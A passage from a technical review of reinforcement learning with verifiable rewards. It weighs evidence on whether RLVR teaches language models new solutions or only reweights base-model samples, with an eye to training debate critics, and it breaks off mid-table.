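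Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, describe the connection between the two objectives. The maximum-likelihood gradient is an infinite sum,

∇log p = ∇pass@1 + ½ ∇pass@2 + ⅓ ∇pass@3 + …

and ordinary reinforcement learning keeps only the first term. Their method, MaxRL, keeps more of them with a small change to the calculation. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up ∇log π(y) over the successful rollouts and divides by the number of rollouts. MaxRL divides by the number of successes. With N rollouts, the result matches the first N terms of the sum on average.

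The table gives the factor by which each method multiplies ∇p and the time each would need to raise p from 0.01% to 50% in the two-response model, assuming exact averages and the same learning rate.

| Method | Factor | Factor at p = 0.01% | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 1 | 1 | about 10,000 |
| GRPO with very large groups | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 100 | about 200 |
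| MaxRL with 8 rollouts | (1 − (1 − p)⁸)/p | 8 | about 1,250 |
| Maximum likelihood | 1/p | 10,000 | about 10 |

People tune the learning rate for each method, so the exact times matter less than how they grow as p₀ shrinks. They grow like 1/p₀ for ordinary reinforcement learning, like 1/√p₀ for GRPO with very large groups, and only like the logarithm of 1/p₀ for maximum likelihood.

The MaxRL row shows why a better objective cannot replace sampling. With eight rollouts, the factor cannot exceed 8, however rare the refutation is. GRPO has a similar limit, and in groups of eight its factor for a very rare success is about 2.65 instead of 100. If no rollout succeeds, MaxRL has no successes to average, so Tajwar and colleagues set the update to zero. *RL2ML* (2026), which generalises the method, uses the same rule. Methods that optimise pass@k directly also give no update when every sample fails.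 For one of them, *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) shows that the gradient is nonzero only when exactly one of the k samples succeeds.

Giving extra weight to a lone success also makes training noisier. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) shows that when a GRPO group contains only one success, the positive part of the update depends on that single response. If the critic's only successful refutation happens to open with a complaint about the proposer's notation, the update reinforces the complaint along with the argument. Averaging over several refutations would mostly cancel out such incidental features.

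When successes do occur, the choice of objective makes a large difference. Tajwar and colleagues trained an image classifier with a reward of 1 for a correct label, a task on which exact maximum likelihood is also possible. Ordinary reinforcement learning made little progress from its low initial success rate, even with very many samples per image. MaxRL closely followed exact maximum likelihood once it had enough samples. They also trained a small model to navigate mazes, and MaxRL with 4 rollouts per maze did better than an ordinary reinforcement-learning method with 128. But they had first given the model some supervised training so that it would sometimes succeed before reinforcement learning began.

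### The ideal result when training penalises change

Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, analyse training with a penalty for moving away from the base model. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model has moved. If the model could represent any set of probabilities, the best one would be

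π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where π₀ is the base model and ∝ means "proportional to". With rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies the odds of a refutation, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). For β = 0.05, the factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million.

Under this objective, a refutation that the base model writes once in a million attempts would therefore rise to a probability of about 99.8%, while one with a base probability of 10⁻¹² would reach only about 0.05%. A refutation would need a base probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹ to reach 50%.

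The formula describes where training would end if it succeeded completely, but an actual run may fall far short of that. With 8,000 rollouts on the claim, the chance of sampling the 10⁻⁶ refutation at least once is about 0.8%. For the 10⁻¹² refutation, it is less than one in a hundred million.

The ideal model also only reweights responses the base model could already produce. It multiplies the probabilities of all successful responses by the same factor, so a successful refutation that was ten times as common as another in the base model stays ten times as common. A response with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero. Even so, a rise in probability from one in a million to 99.8% would look like a new ability in almost any practical test.

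### How training on other claims can help

So far, each response has had its own probability, which changed only through rewards on that claim. A language model uses the same parameters for every claim, so an update on one affects its responses to others. Suppose training reinforces response y′ to claim x′, with advantage A and learning rate η. To a first approximation, the log-probability of a different response y to a different claim x changes by

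η × A × [∇log π(y′|x′) · ∇log π(y|x)]

The dot denotes the inner product, which is positive when the parameter changes that make y′ more likely also make y more likely. In that case, the probability of y rises even if the model has never sampled y.

The claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime can illustrate this. Imagine that a critic needs four steps to refute it without trying values in order:

1. Look at the algebra of the expression.
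2. Ask which n would give all three terms a common factor.
3. Choose n = 41.
4. Point out that the result cannot be prime.

If the critic takes each of the four steps with a probability of 1%, given the steps before it, the whole refutation has a probability of 0.01⁴ = 10⁻⁸. In training with groups of eight, it would appear about once in 12.5 million groups.

Suppose the training set also includes easier claims that each require only one of these steps. The critic refutes those about 1% of the time, so 7.7% of groups contain a success that training can reinforce. If this training raises the probability of every step to 30%, and the improvement carries over to the harder claim, the full refutation will have a probability of 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. That is 810,000 times the original probability, even though the critic has never sampled the full refutation. About 6% of groups on the harder claim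 will then contain it, and training can reinforce it directly.

Drawing many responses from the base model and keeping the best is one way to preview a training run with little compute, but it finds only what the base model already produces with some regularity. Training changes the model between samples, so a series of small updates can lead to behaviour whose initial probability was close to zero.

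The example depends on every step carrying over. If three steps rise to 30% and the fourth stays at 1%, the refutation has a probability of about 0.03% and appears in only one group in about 460. If the critic takes the fourth step only once in a million attempts, the refutation's probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, hardly better than at the start. Experiments on composition have tested how well real models combine separately learned steps.

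Shared parameters can also make a rare refutation rarer. Suppose most false claims in the training set fail for some small number. The critic will earn reward by trying small numbers, and it may become less likely to look at the algebra. If the probability of each of the four steps fell from 1% to 0.1%, the probability of the full refutation would fall from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻¹². The choice of training claims may therefore matter as much as the number of rollouts.

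### What theory says about the base model's coverage

Theorists call the probability a base model gives to good responses "coverage." Their results generalize the 1/p calculation, but each depends on assumptions that a real critic may not meet.

Foster and colleagues define a coverage coefficient as the largest ratio between a response's probability under the ideal penalised model and its probability under the base model. With β = 0.05, the coefficient for a refutation with base-model probability p = 10⁻⁶ is about 998,000, close to 1/p. At p = 10⁻¹² it is about 485 million, far below 1/p, because the penalty caps the ratio at e²⁰.

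Their first theorem gives a minimum number of samples for any algorithm that works across a class of problems. An algorithm that requests rewards for fewer than an eighth of all possible responses needs at least on the order of the smallest of three quantities: the coverage coefficient, a quantity exponential in 1/β, and a quantity exponential in the number of features. The theorem assumes the model is a linear softmax, meaning training can change only the weights on a fixed set of features. It also assumes that the ideal model belongs to this class of models and that the learner can find responses only by sampling.

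The bound is for the worst case. The proof uses a case in which the learner rarely sees the one good response unless its parameters are already almost right. The learner must either search an enormous space of parameters or keep sampling from the base model until it finds that response. A critic that can practise on easier claims has a third option, so the theorem does not rule out the four-step example.

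Foster and colleagues construct an algorithm that draws many responses from the base model but requests rewards only for those whose rewards would add new information. The number of samples it needs grows with the coverage coefficient, but the number of rewards does not. That would help when each judgement is hard to obtain. They also prove a limit on algorithms that explore only by sampling from the models they train. If a standard conjecture about the difficulty of certain logic problems holds, no such algorithm can guarantee both few rewards and a reasonable running time for every linear softmax problem.

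Foster and colleagues' last main result is closer to the four-step example. A model can cover a whole response poorly but cover each step fairly well. If the ideal critic takes each of the four steps almost every time, it is about 100 times as likely as the base model to take each step, but about 100 million times as likely to produce the full refutation. They prove that a specially designed algorithm can learn with a number of samples that depends on the step-by-step ratio. The proof assumes that the ideal model is a linear softmax at every step and that the algorithm can restart from any partial response. They regard the result as a proof of concept, and it does not apply to standard GRPO training.

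In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study where coverage comes from. Their "coverage profile" for a number N is the probability that a response from a target model is at least N times as likely under the target as under the base model. If the target is the base model's own successful responses, the coverage profile is the share of claims on which the base model succeeds with probability 1/N or less. If 5% of claims have a success rate below 1 in 10,000, picking the best of about 10,000 responses per claim will leave a few percent of the claims without a refutation.

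Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for this best-of-N method. For methods such as GRPO, they write only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary and that the question is less well understood. Their main theorem shows that pretraining with maximum likelihood produces good coverage of the training data given enough examples. The number of examples needed does not have to grow with response length, as it can for the usual measure of prediction error. The theorem assumes that the training examples are independent and that the model class includes the true distribution of the data. Applying it to a later task also requires assuming that the data contain good responses to that task. If the pretraining data contain almost no refutations of a certain kind of claim, the theorem gives no reason to expect the model to produce them.

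In experiments on a graph-reasoning task, they also found that coverage can get worse during pretraining even as prediction error improves. A base model that predicts text better may therefore sample fewer rare refutations.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, prove that when a base model gives the correct response probability α, a version of policy gradient needs a number of reward checks roughly proportional to 1/α to make that response reliable. When α is no better than random guessing, this number can grow exponentially with response length. They assume a linear model with fixed features, exactly one correct response per prompt, and a clear margin between correct and incorrect tokens. A debate critic's task is easier because there are usually many acceptable ways to state a refutation.

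They also ran a simulation with responses of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32. The inputs came in 32 clusters, and the base model gave the correct response a probability below 10⁻¹² in four of them. After 4,000 updates with 1,024 samples each, the probabilities for those four were still near zero, even though the model used the same weights for every cluster and had improved on others. This shows that skills don't always carry over, but the clusters lay in almost perpendicular directions, so most of what the model learned about one had no bearing on the others. A language model's representations of different mathematical claims probably overlap much more.

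The four clusters did improve when the reward checked every token as the model wrote it. In the theory, such checks reduce the search from all 32¹²⁸ possible responses, a 193-digit number, to a number that grows like 32 × 128, or 4,096. Similarly, a critic that could check each step of the four-step refutation and retry it until it was right would need about 400 attempts on average instead of 100 million. Checking only the finished refutation would not reduce the number of attempts.

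Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu also compared a base model, Qwen3-8B-Base, with its fully trained version on 500 mathematics problems. The trained version was more reliable on many of them, but both models failed completely on the hardest. They conclude that the later training did not enable the model to solve problems on which the base model had no measurable success. But they estimated each success rate from only 64 responses, so a problem with no successes could still have had a true success rate as high as 4.6%.

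## Evidence that training mostly reweights what the base model samples

Yue and colleagues tested whether RLVR lets language models solve problems they could not solve before. They drew between 128 and 1,024 responses per problem from models before and after training. With enough attempts, the base models solved as many problems as the trained ones, and usually more. The researchers concluded that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more often and does not add new ones. In their NeurIPS 2025 slides, they limited this conclusion to current open-source RLVR.

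### Curves that cross

The main comparison covered three kinds of task:

| Task | Models before RLVR | Tests |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LLaMA-3.1-8B | GSM8K, MATH500, Minerva, Olympiad, AIME24, AMC23 |
| Programming | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | LiveCodeBench, HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Mathematics with images | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista, MathVision |

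The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters. Most of the trained versions were public releases from other groups, which had used GRPO or a close variant. Yue and colleagues sampled both models in each pair at temperature 0.6, with the same prompt and no worked examples. The base models often wrote badly formatted answers, so the lack of examples probably lowered their scores and cannot explain why they did so well at large k.

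At k = 1 the trained models were clearly better, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32B base model led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at k = 128. On AIME24, a set of 30 problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, one trained model started nearly 30 points ahead and still fell behind. The curves for the programming and image tasks were similar. The slides show the same pattern for Magistral-medium, a larger model with near-frontier reasoning at the time.

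An invented example shows why such curves cross. Suppose a base model succeeds in 20% of its attempts at each of 70 problems and never solves another 30. Its pass@1 is 14% and its pass@128 is almost 70%. Training raises the success rate to 80% on 50 of the 100 problems and lowers it to zero on the rest, so pass@1 becomes 40% and pass@128 becomes 50%. The curves would look the same whether all 50 problems came from the original 70 or five of them were problems the base model never solved. Because the curves average over problems, their crossing doesn't prove that training added nothing.

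The pattern still appears in newer models, though some of the evidence is thin. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's report on reinforcement learning, describes a run on Qwen3-14B in which pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those pass@64 scores match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the drop may be a single problem.

### Problems gained and lost

Yue and colleagues also listed which problems each model solved. On AIME24, the 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Training could therefore have produced a gain on only seven problems. If those seven are typical of problems the base model fails, finding no gains among them is compatible, at 95% confidence, with training making up to 35% of such problems solvable.

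The paper lists programming results for about 50 LiveCodeBench problems. The base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, all but one of which the base model had also solved. On Minerva, training increased the number of problems with success rates near 100% and reduced the number with rates of 10% or 20%, but it also increased the number that the model never solved.

Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, sampled a 1.5B model 256 times on each MATH500 problem, before and after RLVR, and grouped the problems by how many attempts succeeded. Of the problems the base model solved in 65 to 128 attempts, 83% moved into a higher group after training. Of those it solved only one to four times, 61% stayed in the same group and 17% dropped to no successes.

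The 17% is weaker evidence of loss than it seems, because a problem with a true success rate of 1 in 256 has a 37% chance of going unsolved in a second set of 256 attempts, even without any training. The finding that more than three quarters of the rarely solved problems did not move up is firmer. It suggests that training may also leave a critic's rare refutations rare, even when the base model can produce them.

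Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, found more gains than Yue and colleagues did. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through about 7,500 problems and tracked the test problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some of these became solvable, mostly early in training, but more problems that had been solvable stopped being so. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder tests barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

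In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems for which all eight rollouts had failed. GRPO would have provided no learning signal on these problems, but here each failure received a reward of −1, so the update made the failed responses less likely. Pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder tests. The researchers used one training set and 7B models, so it is unclear how far the result extends.

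*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports a similar early gain from applying reinforcement learning to a far larger pretrained model, with a trillion parameters and no prior supervised fine-tuning. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The paper attributes the early rise to reasoning patterns that were dormant after pretraining, but still treats pretrained knowledge as a firm upper limit. Some of the early rise may also come from learning the required answer format, which the training rewarded separately.

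### How coverage changed during one training run

For a more controlled experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level mathematics, and kept 821 others for testing. These are its scores, in percent, over the course of a GRPO run:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@256, training problems | Pass@1, test problems | Pass@256, test problems |
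|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell by two points. On the test problems, pass@1 rose by only 3.2 points over the same period and pass@256 fell by 4.4. Most of the later improvement was therefore specific to problems the model had practised many times. Stopping at step 150 would have kept most of the general improvement and lowered pass@256 by less than a point.

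The run also gave the model little chance to find rare solutions. Each step used 128 problems with eight rollouts per problem, so 450 steps come to about 230 rollouts for each training problem, fewer than the 256 attempts used to test the base model. A solution with a constant 1 in 10,000 chance per attempt would have had only about a 2% chance of appearing during the run. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about training with far more rollouts, and some longer runs have given different results.

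### Different algorithms and more rollouts

Using the same problems, Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO), which differ in details such as how they calculate advantages. On the test problems, pass@1 ranged from 23.8% to 28.1% and pass@256 from 67.0% to 69.7%, compared with a pass@256 of 69.1% for the base model. Three algorithms beat the base model at k = 256, but by at most 0.6 points, or about five problems, so none clearly extended what the base model could solve.

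Yue and colleagues also calculated a "sampling efficiency gap", the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. By the published scores, it was between 41 and 45 points for all six algorithms on the test problems. A perfect reweighting would close this gap, so the base model had many solutions that training had not yet made reliable. The measure assumes that training cannot exceed the base model's pass@256, which is the point in dispute. Because all six algorithms learn from the model's own unaided responses, their similar scores are little evidence about methods that explore in other ways.

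Increasing the rollouts per problem from 8 to 32 slightly raised the trained model's pass@128, though the base model still overtook it eventually. Yue and colleagues could run only 220 steps at this setting, and pass@1 was still rising when training stopped. The increase helps with moderately rare solutions but does little for very rare ones. By the formula for groups of rollouts, it raises the chance of seeing a solution with a 1% rate from 7.7% to about 27.5%, but the chance of seeing one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 only from 0.08% to 0.32%.

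Two other changes failed to restore the lost coverage. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much lower. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's temperature until its responses were about as varied as the base model's. The trained model then did slightly better but still fell short of the base model, so training had evidently done more than make its choices less random.

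### Checking solutions by hand

At large k, the results depend heavily on problems that a model solves in only a few of its attempts, and lucky answers distort the results most on these problems. Yue and colleagues therefore read the responses to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the base model had 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one response reached the answer by valid reasoning. The same was true for 23 of 25 with the trained model.

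The researchers removed 12 AIME24 problems that looked easy to guess. Among the rarely solved problems that remained, the base model produced valid reasoning for five of six and the trained model for four of six. The base model's count excludes a seventh problem because its reasoning skipped steps. On the image problems, both models produced valid reasoning for seven of eight.

These checks show that many of the base model's rare successes came from valid reasoning. A problem counted if just one response was good, so the checks don't measure what fraction of the model's correct answers had valid reasoning. The samples outside GSM8K are also very small.

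One of the two base-model solutions that the paper prints as correct shows how hard this kind of grading can be. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then uses 805 instead of 905 as the sum of 437 and 468. The two errors cancel out, so it still reaches the right answer, 73. Its method is sound, so counting the solution as evidence of mathematical ability is defensible. In a debate, though, an opponent could attack either sum, and a judge who checked it would find the error.

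### What perplexity can show

Even when both models solve a problem, the trained one might use a new line of reasoning. Yue and colleagues looked for this with perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a given text. For a response of T tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens)

Yue and colleagues picked two AIME24 problems at random and sampled 16 responses to each from the 7B base model and 16 from its trained version. They then calculated the base model's perplexity on every response. Perplexity is 1 when the model gives every token a probability of 1, and it rises as the tokens become less likely. The trained model's responses had perplexities similar to those of the base model's lower-perplexity responses. Yue and colleagues took this as evidence that the base model was already likely to produce the trained model's responses.

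But perplexity is an average over tokens, so it can be low even when a few steps are very unlikely. Suppose the four-step refutation of Euler's claim from the previous section takes 1,000 tokens, and the base model's perplexity on it would be 1.20 if each of the four key steps were almost certain. Giving each step a probability of 1% raises the perplexity only to about 1.22, but it makes the whole refutation 100 million times less likely. Low perplexity therefore shows that most of a response is in the base model's usual style, but the base model might still almost never take the decisive steps.

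Two problems are also a very small sample. The trained model solved no AIME24 problem that the base model had missed, so there were no newly solved problems to analyze. A more direct test would be to find the key idea in a trained model's solution and count how often the base model uses it.

Kim and colleagues found signs that RLVR training changes the quality of solutions as well as their frequency. In a version of the control described earlier, they trained a copy of the base model on up to eight of the base model's own correct responses per training problem. Its accuracy on MATH500 rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. A second copy, trained on the RLVR-trained model's correct responses, reached 74.2%, close to the RLVR-trained model's 74.8%.

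Kim and colleagues concluded that RLVR had produced responses of a quality that the base model's output lacked. The base model may instead have written such responses occasionally, with few of them appearing in a selection of eight. Either way, copying the base model's typical successes did not match the effect of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning might likewise teach a critic to express a familiar refutation much better without teaching it any new ones.

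### Learning from a stronger teacher

In distillation, a model learns to imitate a stronger model's responses. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. The distilled version solved more problems than the base model at every k, while an RLVR-trained version solved fewer than the base model at large k. A 7B model can therefore learn solutions that its base version rarely or never samples, so the model's size does not explain RLVR's shortfall.

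The teacher supplied solutions that RLVR would have had to find, so the comparison does not show that distillation is a better way to explore. To test what the teacher contributes, Kim and colleagues trained a model only on the teacher's answers to questions the base model could already solve. Its accuracy improved, but the range of problems it could solve did not grow meaningfully. DeepSeek's own distilled model, which reportedly learned from 800,000 teacher responses, did solve a wider range. Kim and colleagues concluded that distillation widens the range only when it adds new knowledge, and that the teacher's style of reasoning is not enough.

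A fairer comparison starts both methods from the same checkpoint. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) cites one from the Qwen3 technical report, in which on-policy distillation improved pass@64 on mathematics and reinforcement learning left it unchanged. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the responses and the teacher guides it on each one, so it can learn even from failed attempts.

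A small amount of help may be enough for a model to learn solutions it does not already sample. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* used a teacher only for selected problems near the limit of what the model could solve. Once the model began to succeed on some attempts, ordinary reinforcement learning could continue the training. This improved pass@256 more consistently than RLVR alone. A debate critic could learn unfamiliar refutations in the same way if a stronger critic were available. A developer training its most capable model has no stronger model to use as a teacher, and would need people or specialised tools to supply the refutations.

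### MATH-Beyond

Ordinary benchmarks leave little room to observe new abilities, because base models already solve most of the problems when sampled many times. In the controlled experiment by Yue and colleagues, the base model's pass@256 on MATH500 was 96.2%, which leaves 19 of the 500 problems unsolved. *MATH-Beyond* (Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) introduces a benchmark built from problems that base models fail.

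The researchers started with 53,682 problems from two public datasets. Removing multiple-choice questions, questions that referred to images and others that were hard to grade automatically left 34,515. They then kept problems that a 7B reasoning model had failed in all 16 attempts, took a random portion of these, and used two stronger models to confirm the reference answers, because a wrong reference answer would make a problem look impossibly hard. Removing overlaps with existing tests left 184 problems.

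Next, they drew 1,024 responses to every problem from each of 21 models with up to 8 billion parameters. There were 181 problems that at least one model failed and 41 that all 11 base models failed. GPT-5 rated the problems as not especially hard for people, with a median difficulty of 4 out of 10.

For each trained model, the benchmark counts how many of the problems that its base model failed it can solve within 1,024 attempts:

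| Trained model | Training method | Problems the base model failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 6 (5.2%) |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 1 | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9 (7.8%) |
| Nemotron-1.5B, version 2 | Longer reinforcement learning | 115 | 11 (9.6%) |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21 (21.2%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 66 (58.9%) |
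| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 77 (66.4%) |

The low figure for DeepScaleR is striking because the model had probably seen some of these problems in training, since one of the two source datasets was released with it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suggest that Skywork-OR1 did better because its training used a higher temperature and kept its responses more varied. But Skywork-OR1 is also larger and has a different base model, so the table isn't enough to confirm this explanation. They also caution against comparing the distilled models directly with the others, since the training differed in many ways.

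Chance may account for some of the smaller gains. An untrained model that solves a problem once in 5,000 attempts has a 19% chance of solving it in a second set of 1,024 attempts. Without a second sample from each base model, it is hard to tell how much of a 5% or 10% gain came from training. That possibility strengthens the case that these runs added little, though the models are small by current standards.

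### Why rare solutions can disappear

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) describe negative interference, in which updates on one problem make correct answers to another less likely. They argue that it harms hard problems most. Easy problems produce most of the successes and therefore most of the updates. If these updates make the solution to a hard problem less likely, the model samples that solution less often, and training has fewer chances to reinforce it.

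In one set of experiments, the trained models became steadily less likely to reproduce correct solutions that the base model had written. Interference between two points in training was strongly correlated with the drop in pass@128, which is consistent with interference causing the drop but does not prove it.

Qwen2.5-Math models can solve problems by writing code or by reasoning in words. Reasoning in words worked better on the training problems, so the models gradually stopped writing code, although code had worked better on the Minerva benchmark. With ordinary GRPO, the 7B model's pass@1 on Minerva rose from 11.6% to 29.4%, while its pass@256 fell from 66.9% to 60.7%.

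Nguyen and colleagues then trained only on problems for which the model's most likely answer was wrong, and added a penalty for forgetting the base model's responses. Pass@1 reached 30.4% and pass@256 rose to 71.7%. They made both changes at once, so it is unclear from these scores which helped more. Ordinary GRPO raised the same model's pass@1024 on AIME 2024 from 81.8% to 84.8%, so even without these changes, shrinkage was not universal.

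### If debate critics follow the same pattern

These studies rewarded correct answers, not refutations, so their results may not apply to debate critics. If they do, training would still be useful. A judge usually reads only one or a few critiques, so a refutation that appears in 30% of a critic's attempts will often be missing from the debate. Raising that rate to 90% would be a large improvement, even though the base model already sampled the refutation.

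The danger is that training could make already rare refutations even rarer. Suppose 95% of a proposer's false claims have a familiar flaw and 5% have an unusual one. Training raises the critic's success rate from 30% to 90% on the familiar flaws but lowers it from 1% to 0.1% on the unusual ones. Overall, the critic refutes about 86% of the false claims, up from 29%. But if the proposer switched entirely to the unusual flaw, the trained critic would refute it in about 1 of every 1,000 debates, compared with 10 for the base model.

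Developers could recover some of these losses by keeping the base model as a second critic. If 1% of its critiques contained the refutation, they would need to sample about 300 for a 95% chance of obtaining it. They would also need a way to pick it out from the rest, which is practical for a counterexample that a program can check but much harder for an argument in prose.

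## Evidence from longer training and stricter grading

Researchers who think RLVR can teach a model new solutions have two main replies to Yue and colleagues. They argue that the training runs were too short and covered too few kinds of problem, and that counting correct final answers gives the base model credit for lucky guesses. Tests of longer runs have mostly supported the reweighting view. Stricter grading has produced better evidence of new solutions, but so far only for a model that had only been pretrained before RLVR.

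### A longer and broader training run

In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as their base model, which had already learned to reason at length by imitating a stronger model. They trained it for about 16,000 GPU-hours on roughly 136,000 problems: 40,000 mathematics problems, 37,000 logic puzzles, 25,000 science questions, 24,000 programming tasks and 10,000 instruction-following exercises. Yue and colleagues had used 2,000 training problems in their controlled experiment, all in mathematics.

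Long runs often stall because the model settles early on a narrow range of responses, which leaves little variety to reinforce. Liu and colleagues took several steps to prevent this, including sampling rollouts at a temperature of 1.2, which can roughly double the frequency of a step that has a 1% probability at a temperature of 1. In their early tests, training at 0.6 was unstable and ended with lower scores.

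Liu and colleagues also loosened GRPO's limit on how quickly a token can become more likely. The algorithm stops reinforcing a token once its probability has risen by a set proportion since the model wrote the rollouts. With a limit of 20%, a token needs about 26 rounds of rollouts to rise from 0.01% to 1%, even if every round reinforces it. They set the limit at 40%, which cuts this to about 14 rounds.

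A small KL penalty kept the model close to a reference model. When validation scores fell or stopped improving, the researchers replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training and restarted the optimiser. Extending the first of the eight training stages without a reset sharply lowered the model's scores on programming problems from Codeforces.

In theory, resets also let a model move further from its starting point. With a fixed reference model, ideal training multiplies the odds of a refutation by e^(1/β). After a reset, the next stage can apply this factor again, so m stages multiply the odds by e^(m/β). With β = 0.05, a refutation with a base probability of 10⁻¹² would reach about 0.05% after one stage and more than 99.99% after two. Liu and colleagues used a much weaker penalty, β = 0.0001, which by this formula hardly constrained the model even in the first stage.

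*Scaling Up RL* reports average pass@1 gains of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 25.1% in science, estimated from 16 responses per problem. It also reports average gains of 54.8% on logic puzzles and 18.1% in following instructions, measured by average reward, which can include partial credit. The paper gives no results for pass@k at large k, so reweighting alone could account for all of these gains.

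Part of the improvement on puzzles came from learning the required answer format. The base model consistently put its answers in a box, as is usual in mathematics, but the puzzles required different tags, so it scored badly even on simple arithmetic. Training fixed this easily. On harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress. Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to missing reasoning skills or background knowledge, and suggest that the model may need more fine-tuning data.

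### Solutions kept, gained and lost

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) tested the same series of models with thousands of attempts per question. Four of these researchers had also worked on *Scaling Up RL*. The team rewrote the puzzle prompts and allowed answers in other notations, so the base model no longer lost credit for a correct answer in the wrong format.

For each question, they record whether the base model and the trained model each produce at least one correct answer within a fixed number of attempts. P is the number of questions that both models solve, E the number that only the trained model solves, and S the number that only the base model solves. From these they calculate:

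- retention = P / (P + S)
- discovery = E / (P + E)
- net change = (E − S) / (P + E + S)

The first version of the 1.5B Nemotron model solved 2,400 questions that the base model also solved (P) and 36 that the base model did not (E), but it failed 163 that the base model solved (S). It kept 93.6% of the base model's solved questions, and only 1.5% of the questions it solved were new. The net loss was 127 questions, or 4.9% of those that either model solved.

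The comparison covered mathematics, programming, science, logic and factual questions. Most models had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 at the others. The OLMo model had 256 attempts, at mathematics only, and the vision model had 8,192 attempts at mathematics with images. In the table below, the gains are a share of the questions that the base model failed, and the losses are a share of those it solved:

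| Trained model | Gained | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 1.5B, version 1 | 36 of 841 (4.3%) | 163 of 2,563 (6.4%) |
| Nemotron 1.5B, version 2 | 48 of 841 (5.7%) | 175 of 2,563 (6.8%) |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 28 of 633 (4.4%) | 56 of 2,771 (2.0%) |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 26 of 633 (4.1%) | 86 of 2,771 (3.1%) |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 8 of 509 (1.6%) | 23 of 2,441 (0.9%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus 14B | 16 of 453 (3.5%) | 23 of 2,497 (0.9%) |
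| OLMo-2 1B | 83 of 682 (12.2%) | 104 of 865 (12.0%) |
| Open Vision Reasoner 7B | 3 of 519 (0.6%) | 4 of 785 (0.5%) |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. If training had changed nothing, repeated sampling would produce about as many apparent gains as losses, so chance does not explain an imbalance like 163 losses to 36 gains. Chance could explain the smaller imbalances for Phi-4, OLMo and the vision model.

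The base models already solved most of the questions, so training could remove many more solutions than it could add. For every model except the two 1.5B ones, the share of unsolved questions that became solved was at least as large as the share of solved questions that became unsolved. The results therefore show that current training adds few solutions on these tests, but they don't show that a model is more likely to lose a solution it has than to gain one it lacks.

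The sampling settings may also exaggerate the losses. Wu and colleagues sampled at T = 0.6 with a top-p cutoff of 0.95, which limits each step to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 95%. If a model is choosing between two tokens, these settings exclude the less likely one unless its original probability is above about 15%. Training that lowers the probability of a useful step from 20% to 10% can therefore make a solution disappear from the test, even though the model would still find it regularly at T = 1 without the cutoff.

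The longest sampling runs used puzzles from Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated tasks that was also part of the model's training:

| Puzzle | One attempt: base, trained | Largest budget: base, trained |
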